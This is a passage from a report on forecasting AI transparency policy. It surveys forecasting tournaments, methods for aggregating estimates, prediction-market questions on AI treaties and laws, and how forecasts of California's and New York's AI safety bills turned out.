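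The LEAP figures are weak evidence about disclosure, because a government can block one release without making any company publish its research. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance to a blocked release by 2030 should give a much lower chance to total research transparency by then, because transparency would require lasting rules for every frontier developer. The survey provides no basis for estimating how much lower.

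### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), was more demanding for participants. It ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* asked volunteers for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, 169 people in total.

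Participants first forecast alone, so the organisers could record each person's views before others influenced them. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online groups, as Clancy (2023) explains in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. The organisers also had superforecasters and experts debate each other, and paid for persuasive arguments. Each team wrote up the main arguments behind its members' forecasts, which members could revise until the end of October.

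Forecasters in 2022 could not be rewarded for being right about 2100, so for distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other participants' forecasts. If you expect the others to think carefully, the best way to predict their answers is to think carefully yourself. The same method would suit a question about total research transparency. Its weakness is that it rewards people for finding the consensus, so someone who believes the consensus is wrong earns nothing for being right.

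Participants argued for four months, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports final median estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 of 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. Some participants gave more ordinary reasons. One recalled waiting over a week for replies and forgetting the argument by the time they came.

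Hadshar reports that discussion narrowed the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the arrival of advanced AI by 38% but widened the spread among AI specialists by 35%. On a related question the specialists' spread tripled, but only five of them answered it, so one person's change of mind could have caused most of the increase. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas about the future.

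In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. Karger said the best question they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. People who disagree about total research transparency may have the same difficulty if their disagreement comes from general views about how governments behave under pressure rather than facts that will be settled soon.

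### How accurate the forecasters were

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results, including those for four questions on AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
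|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters underestimated its progress more. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. They expected direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air to reach at least thirty times the amount companies captured in 2024, and the experts were less accurate on this question. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily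 be due to chance.

Participants did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The same rule would give total research transparency a probability near zero. That forecast would probably score well, as the rule does on most radical proposals, but the rule would miss the rare proposal that succeeds.

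The LEAP experts may also have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them in September 2026. The forecast's Brier score was fairly good, at 0.16, but someone who gives 60% to a fifteen-year period is unlikely to have expected success in the first year. A panel that underestimates AI progress could also underestimate how soon governments will face pressure to act, although that pressure could lead to secrecy as easily as openness.

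The institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views about the long-term risks were all close to zero. So a good short-term record would not settle who is right about a distant political change. Karger adds that most of the evidence about how to forecast comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Every estimate of total research transparency discussed so far is 20% or lower.

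### Delphi and IDEA

Smaller groups can use cheaper procedures. In a Delphi study, panelists answer a questionnaire anonymously over two or more rounds. Between rounds, the organiser sends them a summary of the answers and reasons. Anonymity makes it easier for panelists to change their minds and harder for a senior colleague to dominate. The usual aim is a consensus or a group forecast. Policy Delphi, a variant for questions without a single correct answer, aims to bring disagreements into the open.

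IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Suppose five specialists use it to judge the chance that an American law requiring total research transparency will be in force by the end of 2035. (The figures are invented.) They investigate alone and give private answers of 1%, 5%, 7%, 10% and 40%. A facilitator shows them the answers without names, and they discuss the reasons. The person at 40% had counted a law requiring redacted audit reports, which is filtered transparency. The person at 1% had forgotten that Congress might pass such a law to carry out a treaty.

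All five then estimate again in private, and answer 3%, 5%, 7%, 10% and 15%. The average has fallen from 12.6% to 8%, mostly because they are now forecasting the same event. They don't have to agree, because the facilitator combines the final answers with a formula. This prevents anyone from imposing their estimate on the group by refusing to compromise.

### Combining five estimates

The simplest way to combine the five answers is to take their mean, which is (3 + 5 + 7 + 10 + 15) / 5 = 8%. The median, the middle answer, is 7%. A third method is the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so the five answers become roughly 0.031, 0.053, 0.075, 0.111 and 0.176. The fifth root of their product is about 0.075, which converts back to a probability of 0.075/1.075, or about 7%.

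The choice hardly matters for these answers, since few decisions depend on whether the probability is 7% or 8%, but it matters a great deal when one person's answer is far from the rest.

| Five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7, 10, 15% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.1, 5, 7, 10, 15% | 7.4% | 7% | 3.6% |
| 3, 5, 7, 10, 60% | 17% | 7% | 10.3% |

One very low answer barely changes the mean, but one very high answer can raise it a lot. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, so moving an answer from 3% to 0.1% counts as a big change, and a single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either outlier is, which is useful if the person at 60% misread the question but a drawback if that person knows something the others don't. It helps to find out which is true before choosing a formula.

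Medians also cause trouble when the probabilities of several outcomes must add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide their probability between a treaty, a national law and neither: 60/30/10, 30/60/10 and 10/30/60. The medians are 30%, 30% and 10%, which add up to only 70%. The means are 33%, 40% and 27%, which add up to 100%. Murphy and colleagues switch from medians to means on questions of this kind for this reason.

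Combining forecasts usually makes them more accurate. In the persuasion tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports a larger gain from an older American government tournament, in which the winning team's best methods of combining forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. Some of that gain came from training, teamwork and better recruits, so the 60% overstates the benefit of the combining methods alone.

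A pool's accuracy also depends on who is in it. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the ten best AI systems together roughly matched professional forecasters, while all 274 together did much worse. Even a well-chosen pool adds little if its members have all read the same few documents, as people who follow total research transparency probably have.

### How wording moves the answers

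AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, questioned 2,778 of them in 2023. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close because an occupation consists of tasks.

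The format of the answer can affect estimates even more than the question does. Alongside the persuasion tournament, the institute asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction. People who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, since many experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

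Superforecasters can be inconsistent, however. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median probability of 3.8% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only 3% that it would do so by 2100. The probability for 2100 can't be lower, because the period up to 2100 includes the period up to 2070. Some of them may not have noticed that both questions were about the same event, because the organisers presented it once as a definition of transformative AI and once as a plain question about growth.

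Small differences in wording matter for unlikely events, because a shift from 3% to 4% raises the estimate by a third. A careful organiser would ask half the panel for the probability of total research transparency as a percentage and the other half for it as odds, then treat any gap between the halves as a rough measure of how much the estimates depend on the format of the question.

### Wanting a policy and expecting it

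Many surveys of experts don't ask for probabilities. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything about AI in 2035 but agreed that nobody is prepared to govern it. This judgement about readiness can't be converted into the probability that any particular law will pass.

Support for a policy is even easier to mistake for a forecast. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) avoided the problem by asking about both. Its 2024 Policy Delphi surveyed 29 European specialists, mainly academics, officials and think-tank staff. In the first round, 86% called robust global governance of AI by 2030 desirable, and 28% called it likely. The 28% is a share of the panel and can't be read as a probability, since everyone who answered "likely" might have meant 60%, or 90%. The sample is small,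 only 12 people answered both rounds, and the researchers did not send participants the full first-round results, as is usual in a Delphi. But the 58-point gap between desirability and likelihood is too wide for these flaws to fully explain.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found similar views in a group closer to the frontier developers. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former staff of frontier companies, about AI systems that automate AI research. Almost all favoured some kind of transparency measure. Five clearly preferred transparency to "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments.

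Yet 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at AI research for their own use, out of public view. Opinion was more divided among the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release such systems. Ten expected them to stay internal, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend. The interviewees aren't a representative sample, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part. One author also developed the categories for sorting the answers alone.

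The measures they wanted also fell well short of total research transparency. They most often proposed mandatory reports on how far AI has automated AI research, more visibility into the systems that companies use internally, and continued human oversight. A company could accept all three and still keep its algorithms secret. In 12 of the interviews, researchers said companies would hold back their best systems to protect a competitive advantage, which is also their main reason not to publish research.

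## Public forecasting questions on AI oversight

Anyone can answer questions on a public forecasting platform, whereas a research institute has to recruit and pay its panel. The platforms show the combined forecast as it changes. One of their closest questions to total research transparency is *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025), which a user posted on the platform Metaculus. Forecasters estimate the probability that a developer will release a frontier model in 2029 that no outside party has evaluated for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. In October 2025 the combined forecast of 49 people was 60%. The question closes on 1 January 2030, and Metaculus plans to settle it two weeks later.

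"Yes" is the bad outcome here, and it takes only one untested model. If developers release twenty frontier models in 2029, and each independently has a 95.5% chance of an outside evaluation, the chance that at least one goes without is 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 60%. The forecast is therefore compatible with routine outside testing, but equally with a 60% chance that some large developer refuses outside tests altogether.

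### What would count as an evaluation

The resolution criteria for such a question must specify how much outside work counts as testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check how a developer ran its own tests, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders usually apply their own methods. If an outsider's review of the company's test report counts, far fewer releases will be classed as untested.

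It can also be unclear whether a release is a new model. Google has promised fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a Google spokesperson, asked about an update to Deep Think, a version of Gemini, said it ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done additional evaluations. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Model Republic that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Similar uncertainty about a release in 2029 could decide how the Metaculus question resolves.

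Some question writers leave such cases to judgement. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* was to be resolved "in the spirit of the question". A reader asked whether "frontier AI companies" meant the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum or any developer. Strict rules avoid that uncertainty but can exclude events that most people would count, as when the LEAP organisers decided that the suspension of two Anthropic models did not qualify.

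### Scores and the readiness index

Metaculus scores forecasts with a logarithm instead of the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, its baseline score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An answer of 50% scores 0, and a correct answer given with near certainty scores almost 100. On sandman's question, 60% would earn 26 points if an untested model appears and lose 32 if none does. The platform averages this score over the life of the question, though it also calculates "spot" scores from the forecast at a single moment. A separate peer score compares forecasters with one another, so someone who always agrees with the crowd gets roughly zero.

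This rule heavily penalizes people who dismiss an unlikely event too confidently. Lowering a forecast from 5% to 1% gains about 6 points if the event doesn't happen, but changes the score from −332 to −564 if it does. A forecaster would need to be very sure that 5% is too high before putting total research transparency at 1%.

Sandman's question is part of Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index*, which combines eight questions about how prepared the world will be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in 2030. The questions came from a November 2024 workshop at The Curve, an AI conference (Hickman, 2025, *Announcing Indexes*). Participants imagined asking an oracle three questions about the world just before AGI arrives. They cut their suggestions to eight, and each participant divided ten points among them. Legislation on companies' safety policies, third-party auditing and transparency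 tied for first with a public list of AI safety incidents.

The index is a weighted average on a scale from −100 to 100. If an untested release counts as −100 and no such release counts as 100, a 60% forecast of an untested release contributes −20 before weighting. The result isn't a probability, and Hickman allows for weights that are purely "vibes-based". An index of progress towards total research transparency would have the same limits, and it could rise for years because of audits and incident reports while companies published none of their research.

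### Outside tests and secret research

An evaluator mainly needs to use a finished model to test it for dangerous capabilities, so the developer can keep its code and methods private. Even much deeper scrutiny doesn't require publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors verify companies' safety claims through "deep, secure access", and argues that public transparency alone isn't enough because many relevant details are legitimately confidential. Under that proposal, an auditor might read the training code while the public sees only the conclusions, which is a form of filtered transparency.

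If total research transparency were in force in 2029, outsiders could test models during training, so a release without outside testing would be very unlikely. But outside testing of every model would be little evidence that the public could see the research. Good auditing might even make total transparency less likely, because a government that already had good auditing would have less reason to go further.

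### Questions about laws and treaties

Questions about government action are no better a measure of whether AI companies will adopt radical transparency. In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, and a 10% chance that the US government would have a formal veto over frontier releases before 2028. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21% in July 2026. Manifold's question of the same name copies the Metaculus rules, under which one new safety requirement on any private developer or deployer, such as incident reporting, is enough for a "yes".

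An executive order could settle that question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has a similar question, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, but its rules exclude executive orders. Someone who quotes either probability as the chance of "AI regulation" leaves out whether executive orders count, which may decide how the question is settled.

Treaty questions are more relevant because Plan A depends on an international deal. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers treaties that control or monitor AI development. In July 2025 it showed a 19% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about whether the two countries will sign such a treaty. In January 2025 its 19 forecasters gave a 35% chance by 2030 and 59% by 2035. Later that year,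 Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, which lists both questions, showed a 26% chance of signing by 2030 and 40% by 2035, and a 16% chance of being party by 2030.

Signing reasonably has the higher probability because countries can sign a treaty without ratifying it. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. But with about two dozen forecasters, the fall from 59% to 40% within a year may reflect who happened to answer as much as any news.

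Total research transparency under a formal treaty can't be more likely than a treaty of any kind, so anyone who accepts the 2025 forecasts should give it a probability of at most about 16–26% by 2030. Kokotajlo's revised 18% for Plan A is within that range. To accept those forecasts as well, he would have to think that most such treaties would resemble Plan A, or that the countries might make a deal without a formal treaty.

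The diplomacy of 2026 has been more modest. In September, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but saw an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks. Days later, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI (Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026), but neither step requires companies to disclose anything.

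### A draft question on total research transparency

A question about total research transparency itself could read: "Will Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all give the public access to nearly all of their frontier AI research for at least 180 consecutive days, ending no later than 31 December 2035?" Access would count whether it came from voluntary disclosure, a national law or an international deal. The question would need rules like these.

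| Clause | Rule | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The three named companies, or whoever takes over their frontier research; each must train a new general-purpose model during the 180 days | A newcomer leads the field by 2035 and stays closed |
| Contents | Code, methods, experiments and records of training runs, including failures; companies may withhold weights, customer data, anything their own researchers can't read, and details that would directly help someone steal weights or build a weapon | How much a company may call dangerous |
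| "Nearly all" | An independent auditor draws 200 non-exempt research records at random from each company, and the public can obtain at least 190 | Whether the auditor had the full set to draw from |
| Public access | Anyone may request an item, whatever their nationality or employer, and everything released is free to read | Charges for faster service |
| Delay | The company releases an item within 30 days of a request | Long queues |
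| Deadline | The 180 days must start by 5 July 2035 | A short suspension in the middle |

The security exception would probably be the hardest part of a question to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal rules for attaching several legal duties to "severe risk" without defining it. It adds that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. A question writer is unlikely to define the security exception more clearly in one sentence.

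The exception for records that human researchers can't read is necessary because Plan A keeps some datasets and training settings hidden from everyone. But it also creates a loophole, because if AI systems do most of the research by 2035, a company could leave large parts of it in records that no employee opens.

Plan A might even fail the delay clause, because a low bidder in its auction for requests could wait longer than 30 days. Counting the 30 days from when a request wins its auction would fix this, but then a company could release very little and still comply.

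Someone has to settle any remaining disputes about how a question resolves. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* relies on reports from at least two major news agencies if people disagree about whether the governments have made a qualifying statement. Journalists can confirm that a document exists, but they couldn't check 200 internal records. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) use expert consensus for a claim nobody can observe directly, asking whether historians in 2060 will agree that humanity faced a greater than 33% chance of catastrophe. For the transparency question, a panel of three named experts with access to the auditor's report would be more practical.

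### Learning from nearer questions

A forecaster who doesn't want to wait until 2035 can use proxy questions, which resolve sooner and are easier to test. A proxy's value depends on how much more likely the nearer event is if the distant one will happen than if it won't.

Take someone who gives total research transparency by 2035 a 5% chance. Suppose this person thinks every frontier model released in 2029 will have an outside evaluation with 70% probability if transparency is coming and 38% if it isn't. (Both figures are invented, but together they imply about 40% overall, in line with Metaculus.) If every model does have an evaluation, the estimate should rise to

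(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.38) ≈ 9%.

If at least one doesn't, the estimate should fall to about 2.5%. The Metaculus crowd can help estimate the 40%, but not the 70% and the 38%, which determine whether the estimate rises or falls and by how much. A forecaster who thinks audits substitute for openness might swap those two figures, and would then lower the estimate on the same news.

Forecasters can estimate those links directly by answering conditional questions. A forecaster might give 20% to a US–China AI treaty by 2030, 30% to total research transparency by 2035 if there is a treaty, and 2% if there isn't. The overall probability of total research transparency is then 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 7.6%. A colleague who gives 5% instead of 30%, but agrees with the other estimates, gets 2.6%. The two can then see that they disagree about what a treaty would contain, since they both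 give a 20% chance that governments will sign one.

When a conditional question asks for a forecast both if an event happens and if it doesn't, only one of the two forecasts can be tested. In Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?*, 11 forecasters gave a treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it didn't. The condition came true and no treaty followed, so Metaculus scored the 1% forecast and annulled the 5% forecast.

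A conditional forecast also does not show that one event would cause the other. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an election. The economy may be worse after the Democrats win because a bad economy helped them win. Likewise, an AI disaster could lead to both a treaty and open research. Open research would then be much more likely in futures with a treaty, even if negotiating the treaty did nothing to cause it.

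### Five dated indicators

Several public questions are worth checking as their deadlines pass. The probabilities are for the events themselves, and the directions in the last column are judgements about total research transparency.

| Deadline | Event | Forecast | Effect if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | The US and China commit to a shared technical test of AI safety | 7% (Manifold, April 2026) | Up |
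| November 2028 | AI or automation is among American voters' five most important issues | 45% (Ren and Khoja, December 2025) | Slightly up |
| 20 January 2029 | A federal rule mandates safety checks for AI models | 25% (sandman's page, October 2025) | Slightly up; more if companies must publish the results |
| End of 2029 | The US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 26% (Metaculus, 2025) | Well up |
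| 15 January 2030 | Metaculus finds that a developer released an untested frontier model in 2029 | 60% (sandman, October 2025) | Down |

The treaty matters most because it could make disclosure mutual, but its terms would matter more than the signing. A treaty that relied on confidential inspections could leave the estimate unchanged or lower it.

If an event would raise the estimate, its absence should lower it, but often by very little. Suppose the shared safety test would raise someone's probability from 5% to 10%. If the test has a 7% chance of happening, its absence should lower the probability only to about 4.6%. Most people already expect the two governments to announce no such test in 2027, so its absence would be weak evidence. The indicators also overlap. A disaster that made AI a leading election issue could also lead to the federal rule, and a forecaster who adjusted fully for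 both would count the same cause twice.

### Why long questions attract little effort

Distant questions can draw fewer forecasters, partly because the results take years to arrive. The question about a safety law or order in 2026 had 820 forecasters, against 49 for untested models in 2029. Forecasters on sandman's question won't see the result until 2030, while the Metaculus (2026) Cup offers $5,000 in prizes for a season of about four months. People will answer a distant question if the subject is famous enough, but AI disclosure rules aren't famous enough for that. In October 2026, Metaculus showed about 1,900 forecasters on the arrival of general AI, which the crowd expected in 2030, but only 41 on whether companies would share windfall profits five years after it.

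Betting markets have the further problem that a bet ties up money until the question settles. In March 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance of a moratorium by the end of 2033 at 23%. A trader who was sure the true figure was 5% could buy "no" for 77 cents and expect 95 cents back. The trader would earn less than 3% a year, even if the price was 18 points too high.

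Some displayed prices aren't forecasts. The page for the US–China safety test shows 25%, but nobody had traded, so 25% is apparently the opening price. The 7% in the table comes from an automated analysis printed on the same page.

Platforms can reward forecasters sooner by asking where a long-range forecast will stand in a few days or weeks. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) did this for the question about federal safety checks and resolved in 11 days. The crowd gave "yes" a 30% chance, the answer was "no", and the baseline score was 48.5. This method gets people to follow a question, but it has the same weakness as the reciprocal scoring in the persuasion tournament.

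### What AI forecasters add

AI systems will answer a question about 2035 as readily as one about next week, and they don't need a prize as an incentive. On short-term questions, they are now about as good as the best human forecasters. In the summer 2026 tournament, Wilson found the professional team ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in 2026.

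Other comparisons are less clear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair.

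All these tests use questions that settle soon. Metaculus scored its spring 2026 round on 297 questions that settled between January and May. Such results are weak evidence of whether an AI system can distinguish a 3% chance from a 15% chance of a political change nine years away. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still thought the systems were weaker than top superforecasters on conditional questions.

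Forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI progress, and the pressure for openness may depend on that progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and that AI solved one in September. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had, as in the persuasion tournament. An AI system trained to forecast like superforecasters may repeat the mistake.

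For a question like total research transparency, AI systems are most useful for work that would exhaust a human panel. An organiser could give several systems twenty versions of the draft question, changing one clause at a time, to learn which clauses affect the answer. The same systems could estimate the probabilities of hundreds of combinations of treaties, elections and disasters, then check that the estimates are consistent. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already presents political forecasts by three AI companies' systems, with the systems' reasons, alongside forecasts by experts and the Metaculus crowd. Readers can use those reasons to find a misread clause or an overlooked route to adoption.

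## How forecasts of earlier AI laws turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of total research transparency yet, but the outcomes of four recent AI law proposals are known. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. The US Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Dated forecasts still exist for three of the four.

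### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. The main objections, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), were that the bill would harm American competitiveness and open models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI also argued that the federal government should handle dangers such as biological weapons. Wiener replied that amendments had limited key duties to models under the developer's control, and that people who adapted someone else's model would be covered only if they spent at least $10 million.

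Both chambers passed the bill at the end of August, which left Governor Gavin Newsom a month to decide. Bettors put the chance of a veto near 50%, although only about 15% of bills are vetoed. In a forum thread about this gap, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, the AI researcher Neel Nanda answered that 50% seemed far too low and suggested 80%. Nanda argued that the opposition was unusually strong and included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who rarely comments on state bills.

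Another participant guessed 60% and called their own large bet against the bill mostly "an emotional hedge". Someone who wants a bill to pass can bet against it so that they at least win money if it fails, but such bets push the price away from what people believe. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, was also named in the thread as one of the three largest holders of bets against SB 1047. Greenblatt picked the right side, but the size of a bet doesn't show what probability the bettor assigned, especially when some bettors are hedging.

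By 20 September, opinion had shifted. On Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, the probabilities were 77% for a veto, 17% for a signature and 6% for the bill becoming law without one. The probability that the bill would become law was 26% on a separate Manifold market and 23% on a third, copied from Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047*. Manifold would have settled the copied question as "yes" only if Newsom signed, so its probability should have matched the 17%. The six-point gap is twice the 3% probability that the most sceptical *AI 2040* author gave to Plan A.

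Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* (2024) lists a real-money market on the bill with 519 traders and $554,000 in volume. Archived probabilities from before the veto are not readily available for that market or for Metaculus' forecasters.

Newsom's usual veto rate was a poor guide to whether he would sign SB 1047. CalMatters (2025) reports that he vetoed nearly 16% of all bills in 2024 and about 18% of those passed in the final days. A forecast based on the thread's 15% would have given SB 1047 an 85% chance of becoming law and earned a Brier score of 0.72, compared with 0.04 for Nanda. CalMatters adds that Newsom also blocks bills because they are controversial or opposed by powerful interests. The veto rate for bills of that kind would have been the right starting point. One participant in the thread asked for evidence that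 this rate was higher, but nobody offered a figure.

Newsom's explanation for vetoing SB 1047 was not much help in forecasting the next bill. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, didn't believe this and argued that a broader bill would have been more likely to be vetoed. A commenter on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* pointed out that Newsom had also asked for narrower rules, aimed at risky uses. A year later Newsom signed a law that again focused on the largest developers. That supports Mowshowitz's argument, though the new law was also much milder.

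### The federal moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down. Opponents, including many Republican governors, said the ban would leave people unprotected because Congress had no national law to replace the state ones. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

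No dated forecast of the moratorium's outcome is readily available from Metaculus, Manifold, or the real-money exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi, and neither is a probability from a named expert, so we can't score how well people predicted it.

The lopsided vote makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. Two days earlier, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had agreed on a five-year version, but Blackburn abandoned it the next day. Many senators who had been willing to accept a moratorium then voted against it because it was going to lose anyway. A forecaster who gave the moratorium a 40% chance on 29 June might have been reasonable, but without a record from that week, it is easy to believe afterwards that everyone knew it would fail.

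### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* calls a "pared down version" of SB 1047. The main dispute was now whether the state should make frontier developers disclose their safety practices. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI, and Wiener revised the bill based on their recommendations.

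The nearest archived forecast is Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, which stood at 51% on 31 January and 47% on 8 June. A later copy of the page shows 52% on 13 September, just after the legislature approved SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and Manifold settled the question as "yes" on 4 October.

Eight months of news had hardly moved the price. In late August, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) described a committee vote that could have killed the bill. The bill survived, yet traders still put the outcome at about even odds. With only 13 traders, a few who had lost interest could have kept the price where it was.

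The 52% also covered more than SB 53, because any new California law focused on AI safety would have counted. Mithani (2025) notes in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* that the state passed a significant number of bills on AI harms and companion chatbots. If some of those might have qualified, traders were giving SB 53 itself less than a 52% chance.

A forecaster who assumed that Newsom would sign SB 53 at his usual rate of about 84% would have scored 0.03, far better than the market. The same rule had failed badly a year earlier on SB 1047, so forecasters had to judge whether SB 53 was more like that bill or an ordinary one. The expert report and Wiener's negotiations with opponents were reasons to think it was closer to ordinary.

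New York's RAISE Act prompted a similar dispute over whether a state should require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A Manifold market on whether there would be a New York AI safety bill in 2025 stood at 25% in January and 24% on 8 June. The state legislature passed the RAISE Act four days later. The market had risen to 63% by 13 September, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December.

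Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The rules of Manifold's main market on SB 1047 excluded a bill "gutted so much that it now essentially does nothing". Under a stricter rule like that, people could have argued for weeks about whether the amended RAISE Act still counted. They would have the same argument about a weakened version of total research transparency, but the changes would be much larger.

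### Scoring the forecasts

The table lists the New York question as a "yes", which is correct whether the question required the bill to be signed or only to pass the legislature.

| Event | When forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
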